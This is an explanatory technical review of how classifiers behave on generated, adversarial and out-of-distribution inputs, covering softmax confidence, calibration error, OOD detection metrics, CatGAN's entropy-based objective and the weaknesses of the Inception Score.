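# Scoring classifiers on generated, adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

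## What a classifier's scores mean on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it may sort handwritten digits into ten classes or label messages to a chatbot as "harmless" or "attack". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and give a probability for every class. Developers usually test them on inputs that resemble those examples. In use, a classifier may also receive a letter instead of a digit, a generated image, or a message written to evade it, and it still returns a class and a probability. Research on scoring classifiers on such inputs, and on training them to be less confident about them, runs from image recognition in the mid-2010s to the safety monitors of commercial language models in 2026.

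### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier network produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, z₂, … into K probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking the exponential of each logit makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and toad, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

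The softmax has no "none of these" option, so it divides the whole probability among cat, dog and toad even when the input is a photograph of a bus. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give cat the same 67% as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the second set to 4, 2 and 0 widens the gaps and raises cat to 87%. A softmax probability therefore measures how far one class leads the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

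In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Its average confidence, meaning the probability it gave its top class, was 91%. They attribute this to the fast-growing exponential function used to compute the probabilities, since a small rise in one logit can change them a lot. Confidence was still of some use in telling digits from noise, because a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

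A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so high confidence does not show that an input is familiar. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it predicted "grasper", its confidence averaged 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic kidney surgery in pigs.

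### Four kinds of test input

For a classifier trained on MNIST, a held-out MNIST digit is an *in-distribution* input because it comes from the same source as the training data. A handwritten letter from a different source is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). A digit-like image produced by a neural network is a *generated* input, whether or not anyone meant it to mislead. An *adversarial* input is one that somebody chose or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) summarises the classic method, which adds small perturbations that lower the true label's score until the network makes a wrong prediction, even though a 7 altered this way still looks like a 7 to a person.

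These categories overlap because two describe where an input comes from, and the others describe how or why it was made. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a generator designed to produce images in the sparse region bordering the training data, so its images are both generated and OOD. Text is both generated and adversarial when an attacker uses a language model to write the attack. Random noise is OOD with no adversary involved.

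Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) also depends on the task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of methods for network-shaped data such as molecules, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain that a detector of new classes should accept a known class from a new domain, while a detector of new domains should flag it. Gutbrod and colleagues use a graded scale instead. They label gallbladder images with surgical smoke "covariate-shifted", because the appearance has changed but the classes have not. They label images of different instruments in related operations "near-OOD" and images of eye surgery "far-OOD".

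### Entropy and KL divergence

Confidence looks only at the top class. Entropy takes in the whole prediction:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of a classifier's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes share it equally. With natural logarithms, a ten-class prediction with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the other nine has entropy 0.50. The top class contributes 0.086 and the rest contribute 9 × 0.046 = 0.414. A prediction with 0.1 on every class has entropy log 10 = 2.30.

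Two predictions with equal confidence can differ widely in entropy. If two classes have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If one class has probability 0.5 and the other nine split the remainder evenly, the entropy is 1.79.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the order of its arguments matters. If u is the flat distribution, KL(p ‖ u) equals log K − H(p), which is 1.80 for the peaked prediction above and never exceeds log K. KL(u ‖ p) is 1.85 for the same prediction, but it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Lee and colleagues use KL(u ‖ p) as a training penalty on outliers, so a prediction that gives even one class a probability close to zero receives a large penalty.

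### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of the departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts n test inputs into bins by confidence, finds in each bin the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by the number of inputs in it:

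ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine images of cats, dogs and toads and five equal-width bins, two of which are empty.

| Confidence | Inputs | Correct | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
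| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The total is about 0.104, and most of it comes from one confident mistake, a dog labelled "toad" at 0.92. A classifier with a low calibration error can still be useless. If seven of ten images show cats, a program that answers "cat, 70%" every time has a calibration error of zero, as Pavlovic points out, even though it cannot distinguish the cat images from the others.

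Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the population of inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to correct a classifier and the data used to test it come from the same distribution. On inputs that belong to no class, every answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero in each bin and the calibration error equals the average confidence. This error is 0.91 for the digit classifier on random noise, and it cannot be below 0.1 for any ten-class softmax.

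Guo and colleagues found the networks of their day overconfident on familiar inputs, but that has partly changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found newer image models such as ConvNeXt and EVA underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single fitted number, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But shifts in the data generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, and temperature scaling failed under severe shifts. On the two heaviest of five levels of image corruption, EVA's calibration error was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

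### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

A detector computes a score S, such as one minus the classifier's confidence, that should be high for the inputs it has to catch. It flags an input when S exceeds a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of attacks or outliers it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. If the classifier abstains on flagged inputs, the threshold also determines its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers.

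Suppose a detector gives three outliers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar inputs scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags inputs that score above 0.5, it misses one of the three outliers and wrongly flags one of the four familiar inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random input the detector should flag scores higher than a random input it shouldn't, with ties counted as half. In this example, the outlier scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give lower scores to the inputs it should flag, as happened on the pig-surgery images, where methods based on the classifier's outputs averaged 0.34.

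A good AUROC can hide a poor detector. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, on a classifier of small photographs. They set one threshold, at a 5% false-alarm rate, and kept it for every outlier collection:

| Outliers | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
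|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC of 90% separates "good" from "excellent". At this detection threshold, a detector with that AUROC missed half the outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the common practice of setting a new threshold for each outlier collection, because a deployed detector has to use a single threshold.

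### Two quantities called FPR95

Many papers also report "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that a detector labels positive, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it labels positive. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR reaches 95%. Papers disagree about which class is "positive", and this changes what FPR95 measures. Liang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts outliers as positive.

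| Positive class | Where the threshold sits | What FPR95 then measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (Liang and colleagues) | The detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs | Share of OOD inputs accepted: the miss rate at 5% false alarms |
| OOD (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The detector catches 95% of OOD inputs | Share of in-distribution inputs flagged: the false-alarm rate at 5% misses |

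Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but changes FPR95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reports both versions of FPR95 for the same detector. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 46.3% of texture images. With the threshold set to flag 95% of texture images, it also flagged 66.9% of familiar images. For images of house numbers, the first rate was higher than the second, at 24.9% and 19.2%, so there is no fixed conversion between the two versions.

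Some papers mix the conventions. *GOLD* (2025), which proposes a detector for graphs, defines FPR95 under one convention and explains it under the other in the same paragraph. Gutbrod and colleagues treat outliers as positive but set the threshold where 95% of familiar data is correctly classified. Both conventions were still in use in 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treated familiar inputs as positive and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treated anomalies as positive. The sections below therefore describe the quantity in words, such as "the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs".

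### Three senses of class balance

"Balance" can refer to how often each class occurs in the training data. The ship dataset of Becktor and colleagues has over five times as many training examples of commercial vessels (3,020) as of green buoys (566).

It can also refer to the *attack share*, the fraction of inputs that are attacks (or, in OOD tests, outliers). In a test, the experimenter chooses this fraction. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five familiar inputs, while in one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier tests 76% of the inputs were outliers. For a fixed detector and fixed kinds of input, the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and AUROC do not depend on the attack share. Precision, the fraction of flags that are correct, does depend on it and can fall sharply when attacks are rare. "Detection error", as Liang and colleagues define it, weights the miss rate and the false-alarm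 rate equally, which is equivalent to setting the attack share to one half.

The remaining sense is how evenly a classifier uses its classes. Averaging its predicted probabilities over a set of inputs gives the *marginal class distribution*. If ten inputs each get the peaked prediction from above, with each peak on a different class, every prediction has entropy 0.50, but the average puts 0.1 on each class and has entropy 2.30. If all ten peaks fall on the same class, the marginal entropy is only 0.50. A classifier that gives a flat prediction for every input also reaches 2.30, so a classifier with an even marginal distribution may be completely confident about each input or not confident at all. Some training objectives include a *balance term* that rewards an even marginal distribution, and they need a separate term to reward confidence on individual inputs.

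## CatGAN: confident on real data, uncertain on generated data, even across classes

Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed CatGAN, a method for learning classes from images when few or none of them have labels. It adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique for training image generators that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. CatGAN's training objective rewards confidence on real inputs and uncertainty on generated ones, with a balance term that favors an even spread of predictions across classes.

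### Training two networks against each other

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The *generator* G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial input G(z), such as an image. The *discriminator* D receives real and generated images and returns the probability D(x) that image x is real. "Adversarial" refers here to the opposed goals of the two networks, not to inputs that an attacker has altered. Both networks train on the same quantity:

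V = mean of log D(x) over real images + mean of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

One training step adjusts the discriminator to raise V, which moves D towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. The next step adjusts the generator to lower V, so that its images get higher values of D. Training uses the derivative of the discriminator's output to work out how to change the generator. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person could also judge the images, but that human judgement can't be differentiated.

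For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones gets 0.75. The generator does best when the two distributions are identical, and the discriminator then returns 0.5 for every image. Ghojogh and colleagues add that training may never reach this equilibrium in practice.

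An ordinary discriminator learns nothing directly about classes. Springenberg notes that it concentrates on whatever the generator does not yet reproduce, which may be noise instead of the shape of a digit. CatGAN's discriminator instead outputs a softmax over K classes, with no output for "real" or "generated". It is trained to make confident predictions on real images, using all the classes equally often, and uncertain predictions on generated images. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies confidently, and to spread them evenly over the classes. Low entropy in the discriminator's prediction therefore stands for "real", and high entropy for "generated".

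### The objective, term by term

The discriminator's training maximises

L_D = H[mean p(y|x)] − mean H[p(y|x)] + mean H[p(y|G(z))]

where p(y|x) is the prediction for image x and the means run over real images x and random inputs z. The first term is the entropy of the marginal class distribution on real images, and it serves as the balance term. From this the objective subtracts the conditional entropy on real data, which is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It then adds the conditional entropy on generated data.

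With ten classes, each term lies between 0 and log 10 = 2.303 nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Four extreme classifiers score as follows:

| Behaviour of the classifier | Marginal entropy, real | Conditional entropy, real | Conditional entropy, generated | L_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure on real images, even across classes, undecided on generated images | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
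| Puts every real image in one class, undecided on generated images | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Undecided on every image | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Sure on every image, even across classes | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

Each term rules out one kind of failure. Without the balance term, a classifier that puts every real image in one class would tie with the good classifier at 2.30. Without the conditional entropy on real data, a classifier that gives every class equal probability on every image would tie with it at 4.61. Without the term for generated data, a classifier that is as confident on generated images as on real ones would tie with it at 2.30. Actual predictions are less extreme. If the good classifier gave its top class 0.91 and every other class 0.01 on each real image, it would score 2.30 − 0.50 + 2.30 = 4.10.

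The generator's training minimises

L_G = mean H[p(y|G(z))] − H[mean p(y|G(z))]

The lowest possible value is −2.30, which the generator reaches when the discriminator classifies each generated image confidently and predicts all ten classes equally often. A generator that produced only perfect sevens would score 0. The two networks' objectives conflict only on the conditional entropy of generated images, which the discriminator is trained to raise and the generator to lower.

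Neither formula uses the correct labels, so a classifier that divided MNIST's digits into ten equal groups by stroke thickness could also score 4.61.

When some images have labels, Springenberg adds the usual cross-entropy penalty, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class. The published formula adds this penalty to an objective that training maximises, which would reward wrong answers, so the plus sign should evidently be a minus.

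### Earlier objectives without a generator

The two terms on real data are older than GANs. In the early 1990s, *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, by Bridle, Heading and MacKay, proposed training a classifier without labels by maximising the entropy of its average prediction minus the average entropy of its predictions. This difference estimates the *mutual information* between input and class, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the predicted class. They named the criterion "firm but fair" and warned that it does not always lead to useful behaviour. Any split of the data into equal groups with fully confident predictions maximises it, whether or not the groups are natural. In their demonstration, a ten-class classifier trained on 30 points from a single round cloud still divided the space into regions with roughly equal numbers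 of points.

*Entropy minimisation* uses only the confidence part. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained classifiers on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled inputs by maximising

log-likelihood of the known labels − λ × total entropy of the predictions on unlabelled inputs

The entropy penalty is largest for unlabelled inputs near a decision boundary, so training moves the boundary into regions where data are sparse. This helps if the classes are well separated, and λ sets how heavily the objective relies on that assumption. Grandvalet and Bengio tested the idea on two overlapping classes in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Averaged over 75 settings, the error rate was 14.1% with entropy minimisation, 14.9% when the same kind of classifier ignored the unlabelled data, and 10.4%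 when it had every label. When the true boundary instead ran through the middle of each cluster, cross-validation selected values of λ close to zero, and the unlabelled data neither helped nor harmed.

With no labels at all, minimising entropy has an easy and useless solution. A classifier can remove a decision boundary altogether, and categories disappear one after another. In 2010, Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, combined the balance term of Bridle and colleagues with a penalty on complicated boundaries:

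F = H[mean p(y|x)] − mean H[p(y|x)] − R

For a linear classifier, R is λ times the sum of the squared weights. On a small example with three clusters, entropy minimisation alone merged clusters, while the two entropy terms without R broke the data into fragments. With all three terms, the classifier started with 50 categories and ended with three. An empty category's weights shrink to zero and add nothing to the penalty, so the strength of R influences how many categories remain. Gomes and colleagues named the method *regularized information maximization* (RIM). On photographs from four categories, with a few labels added, RIM was more accurate than entropy minimisation. They take this as a sign that information about class sizes may help, and they give a version for classes of unequal size.

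### Classes made of noise

A penalty on squared weights constrains a linear classifier much more effectively than it does a deep network. In preliminary experiments, Springenberg found that MNIST separates neatly into ten classes if two or three classes collect common noise patterns and several real digits share a class. This solution is confident and balanced, so it scores high on the two entropy terms for real data.

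CatGAN's generator takes the role of R. If R is set to minus the average entropy of the predictions on generated images, the RIM objective becomes exactly CatGAN's L_D. Unlike a fixed penalty, the generator changes during training. If the classifier relies on a speck of noise to assign a class, the generator can get confident predictions by producing images with that speck, and the classifier's next training steps make it less confident about such images.

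Springenberg illustrated the effect on points in a plane that form two rings, one inside the other, where each ring should be its own class. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each point to the nearest of two centres, failed because distance to a centre does not separate the rings. A neural network trained with RIM also failed, because the objective requires only two equal groups, whatever their shape. Adding a weight penalty or random noise to the RIM network did not help. CatGAN separated the rings. Springenberg tentatively suggests that the discriminator has to place its boundary where it can easily detect an imperfect generator, which "seems to coincide" with the correct division. Other clustering algorithms can also separate the rings by making further assumptions about the data, so the experiment shows the value of the generator relative to RIM, not a new capability.

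### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The image experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Springenberg also trained several classifiers with the generator removed and everything else left in place, which amounts to RIM with a neural network. The figures are error rates on test images:

| Dataset and labels used in training | Network | Without the generator | CatGAN |
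|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | Fully connected | Not reported | 9.7% |
| MNIST, none | Convolutional | Not reported | 4.27% |
| MNIST, 100 | Fully connected | 16.19% | 1.91% |
| MNIST, 100 | Convolutional | 10.75% | 1.39% |
| MNIST, all | Convolutional | 0.53% | 0.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Convolutional | Not reported | 19.58% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, while the fully connected one had no information about which pixels are neighbours. The generator cut the error rate by a factor of about eight in both kinds of network when only 100 labels were available, but made almost no difference when all of them were. But a generator was not enough by itself. When Springenberg trained an ordinary GAN and then fitted a standard classifier to its discriminator's features using 100 labels, the fully connected network had an error rate of 28.71%.

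These were strong results for 2015. The Ladder network, which learns partly by removing noise from its own layers, reached 1.13% error on MNIST with 100 labels and a fully connected network. A simpler version of it reached 20.09% error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, slightly worse than CatGAN. The comparisons missing from the table leave it unclear how much the generator contributed on photographs or in the runs without labels. All these tests measured accuracy on familiar classes. Springenberg did not measure how uncertain the trained image classifiers were about letters, random noise or other inputs that came from neither the dataset nor the generator.

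The runs "without labels" did need some labels at the end. A classifier trained this way sorts images into numbered categories, and nothing in the objective links a category to a particular digit. Springenberg trained with K = 20 categories, then used 100 labeled validation images to give each category the most common label among its images. Later images received the label of their category. Twenty categories make the task easier because two can stand for different ways of writing the same digit. But 100 images average only five per category, so a single unusual image can change a category's label.

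Springenberg called this "half-shot learning" because the matching step involves no training. The fully connected network's error rate fell from 9.7% when 100 labels were used only to name finished categories to 1.91% when 100 labels were part of the training objective. The classifier learned the labelled digits quickly, and their penalty then dropped almost to zero. Springenberg describes the labelled digits as a kind of starting point for the classes.

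### The balance term on batches of 100

Neural networks usually train on small random batches. These work well for the conditional entropies, which are averages over single images, but the marginal entropy depends on the average prediction over the whole dataset. Springenberg estimated it from batches of 100 images and warned that this would be a problem with many categories.

Suppose a classifier assigns each image to a single class with probability 1 and uses ten classes equally often. The true marginal entropy is 2.30, but batches of 100 give about 2.26 on average because a random batch rarely contains equal numbers of each class. With 1,000 classes, the true value is 6.91, but a batch of 100 can contain at most 100 different predicted classes, so the estimate cannot exceed log 100 = 4.61 and averages about 4.54. A classifier that never used half of the 1,000 classes would average about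 4.47. The true entropies of these two classifiers differ by 0.69, but the batch estimates differ by less than 0.1, so the balance term hardly penalises the loss of 500 classes. The estimate is also highest when every image in the batch has a different class, so maximising it favours separating images that belong together.

Springenberg suggested averaging predictions over several batches, or measuring the marginal distribution from time to time on a larger sample.

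### The objection that a good generator is useless

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) reported "less success" in training with an objective similar to CatGAN's, and used its components to grade generated images instead. Their classifier had K + 1 outputs, the extra one for generated images. Trained with 100 labels, it made 93 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images, compared with CatGAN's 191.

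They also found, puzzlingly, that the better classifier came from training with the less realistic generated images. These came from *feature matching*, which requires only that generated images match real ones in their average activations on a middle layer of the discriminator. Its digits were easy to recognise as fake. The other method, *minibatch discrimination*, lets the discriminator compare the images in a batch, so that it can detect when they are all alike. Human judges could tell the resulting digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, close to guessing.

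Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, blame a conflict between the discriminator's two jobs, and they name CatGAN among the methods affected. Once the generator produces perfect digits, a discriminator should treat any given 7 as possibly generated, while a classifier should label it a 7 with high confidence. They therefore give the two jobs to separate networks.

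Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, argue that a perfect generator does not improve the classifier. Their proof is for the version with K + 1 outputs, one for each of the K real classes and one for "generated". If generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, an optimal discriminator gives "generated" a probability of one half on every image. It can divide the other half among the real classes in any way that fits the labelled examples. Any classifier that fits those examples, however badly it does on other images, therefore becomes an optimal solution of the full objective if its class probabilities are halved and the remaining half is given to "generated". This means that training on unlabelled and generated images does not rule out a bad classifier.

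CatGAN has no output for "generated", but a similar result follows from its formula. If real and generated images have the same distribution, their conditional entropies are equal and cancel. L_D then reduces to the balance term, so a classifier that is sure of every image and one that is always undecided both score 2.30.

A perfect generator can still produce a good classifier. In Springenberg's ring experiment, the generator soon learned to reproduce the data, but the classifier separated the rings anyway. Dai and colleagues observe of their own objective that when many solutions are equally good, which one training reaches depends on the optimisation procedure. A classifier can benefit from training while the generator is still imperfect.

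Dai and colleagues argue that a classifier needs a *complement generator*, whose images fall in the gaps between classes. Each real class's logit is a linear function of the features in the network's last hidden layer, and the logit for "generated" is fixed at zero. Training makes all real-class logits negative in the gaps and at least one of them positive on real data. Suppose the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9. The logit for 9 is then positive both at that 4 and at a labelled 9. A linear function that is positive at both ends of a straight line is positive all along it. But the line from one class to the other crosses a gap, where the logit for 9 has to be negative, so the mistake cannot occur. The proof assumes that the dense regions of different classes do not touch, that each contains a labelled example, and that the generator covers the gaps completely.

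To approximate such a generator, Dai and colleagues started from feature matching and added a reward for varied images. On MNIST and the house-number images of SVHN, they also tried a penalty on images that a separate density model considered too typical of the training data. Their best results, next to earlier ones, were:

| Method | MNIST errors out of 10,000, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
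|---|---|---|---|
| CatGAN | 191 | Not reported | 19.58% |
| Feature matching, Salimans and colleagues | 93 | 8.11% | 18.63% |
| Feature matching, rerun by Dai and colleagues | 85 | 6.83% | 16.14% |
| Best model of Dai and colleagues | 79.5 | 4.25% | 14.41% |

The rerun is the fairest comparison because it uses the same modified training set-up as the best model, and it already achieves much of the improvement on CIFAR-10. The experiments also support the theory less directly than the title suggests. The penalty on typical images, which is the part that deliberately makes the generator "bad", reduced errors on MNIST from 85.0 to 79.5, with a spread of about ten errors in each figure. Its effect on SVHN was negligible. Dai and colleagues did not try it on CIFAR-10, where the gain came from more varied generated images.

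Dai and colleagues also tested CatGAN's entropy penalty on real data. Adding it reduced the error rate on SVHN from 4.63% to 4.25%, but raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.41% to 15.82% and the number of errors on MNIST from 79.5 to 89.2. They suggest that early in training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes, the penalty makes it more confident in those mistakes, which are then harder to correct.

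*Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) later combined both views, using realistic images as extra labelled examples and unrealistic ones to push the boundary into the gaps between classes. *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (Hu, Miyato and colleagues, 2017) kept the entropy terms but replaced the generator with a penalty for predictions that change when the input changes slightly. One version applies the penalty to the small change that alters the prediction most. The method could still learn spurious classes. *A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2020) reports that, on CIFAR-10, colour outweighed shape when the method worked directly on pixels, so Hu and colleagues had to use features from a network already trained on labelled photographs.

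## The Inception Score: the same formula used to grade generated images

A GAN's training losses don't show how good its generator is, because each network's loss depends on how strong the other network is. People can judge the images instead, but Salimans and colleagues found in 2016 that their judges' results changed drastically after the judges received feedback on their mistakes. The same paper proposed an automatic grade, the Inception Score. The score is high when Inception, an existing image classifier, is confident about each generated image and predicts many different classes across the whole set.

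### From KL divergence to two entropies

Inception learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, it returns a prediction p(x) with one probability pₖ(x) per class. Their average, the marginal class distribution, is p̄. The score is

IS = exp( mean KL(p(x) ‖ p̄) )

Writing out the KL divergence splits the logarithm of the score into two parts:

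log IS = mean Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x) − mean Σₖ pₖ(x) log p̄ₖ

The first part is minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the second part, log p̄ₖ is the same for every image, so averaging over images only turns pₖ(x) into p̄ₖ. What remains is −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, the entropy of the marginal distribution. Therefore

log IS = H[p̄] − mean H[p(x)]

CatGAN's generator maximises this same quantity, computed from the discriminator's predictions. Unlike Inception, which stays fixed, the discriminator keeps learning from generated images.

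The score ranges from 1 to the number of classes, so the maximum is 1,000 with 1,000 classes and 10 with ten. If a ten-class classifier gives 0.91 to its top class on every image and uses all ten classes equally often, the score is exp(2.30 − 0.50) = 6.06. A generator that always produces the same image scores 1, because every prediction then equals the average.

Salimans and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Online workers looked at an equal mix of real CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images, and correctly labelled 78.7% of them as real or fake. When the generated images were only the top 1% by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%. This supports using the score to rank images from a generator that was not trained to raise it, but Salimans and colleagues warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples.

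### A perfect score for plus and minus infinity

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show the problem with an example in which each "image" is a single number. The real data come from two equally common classes. Numbers in one class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 2, and numbers in the other follow one with mean 1 and variance 2. The judge is the best possible classifier for these data, which knows both distributions exactly. For a number x, its probability for the second class works out as

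p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10, although real data almost never reach 10. With two classes, the highest possible score is 2. A generator achieves it by outputting minus infinity half the time and plus infinity the other half:

| What the generator outputs | Marginal entropy | Average entropy of predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers distributed exactly like the real data | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
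| Any number from −100 to 100, all equally likely | 0.69 | 0.02 | 1.97 |
| Only minus infinity and plus infinity | 0.69 | 0 | 2 |

The perfect generator gets the lowest score of the three. Numbers near zero in the real data could belong to either class, so the classifier gives both classes similar probabilities, which lowers the generator's score. A better classifier would not help, since this one is already optimal and perfectly calibrated on real data. The number 1,000 is extremely improbable under both classes, but it is so much more probable under the second that the classifier gives that class a probability of almost 1. Confident and balanced predictions therefore do not show that inputs resemble real data.

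### Near-perfect scores for unrealistic images

Barratt and Sharma then did the same with Inception itself. They took an image of random pixels, chose a class, and changed every pixel by 0.001 in whichever direction raised the probability of that class. After 100 steps they moved on to the next image and the next class, cycling through all 1,000. The resulting images scored 986, when the highest published scores were around 10. When they started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the images scored about 900 and looked no more natural than before.

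Researchers who use the Inception Score to decide when to stop training, or which of several models to keep, also unintentionally select for images that Inception classifies confidently. Barratt and Sharma expect this to push models towards producing adversarial examples, though they think the effect across the field would be significant only over a long period. A generator that memorised suitable training images would also score extremely well.

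The score depends on details of the classifier that have nothing to do with the images. On the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, two versions of Inception v3 gave scores of 9.74 and 10.85, even though their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (77.2% and 77.7%). An older version of Inception gave 11.24. These differences are much larger than the gap between the two best CIFAR-10 generators in one 2017 comparison, which scored 8.91 and 8.87.

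Using an ImageNet classifier on CIFAR-10 also weakens the link between confidence and realism. The average entropy of Inception's predictions, converted here to nats, was 1.37 on ImageNet's validation photographs, 3.23 on real CIFAR-10 photographs and 4.51 on random pixels. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet. One reason is that ImageNet has many narrow classes, so Inception divides the probability for "cat" among several breeds. Its ten most frequent predictions for CIFAR-10 included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", neither of which matches a CIFAR-10 class.

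### The two entropies during training

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) tracked the two entropies separately while GANs trained on CIFAR-10. The marginal entropy usually fell during training, although it is supposed to measure variety and so should rise as the generator improves. This is probably because the classifier spreads its predictions for a poor generator's images over hundreds of ImageNet classes, which makes the average look varied from the start. As the images become recognisable, the predictions concentrate on the few ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's ten.

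The average entropy of the predictions is supposed to measure quality, but it varied widely even among real photographs, with 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds. A generator could therefore raise its score by producing more trucks and fewer birds, without improving either.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the Inception Score mainly measures diversity, and that there is no reliable evidence that it measures quality. They base this partly on a simulation in which each point belongs to its own class with complete certainty. The score generally fell as they removed points at random. But the average entropy of the predictions is always zero in this simulation, so the simulation could only have shown an effect of diversity. The measurements on real images of trucks and birds are better evidence that the quality term is unreliable.

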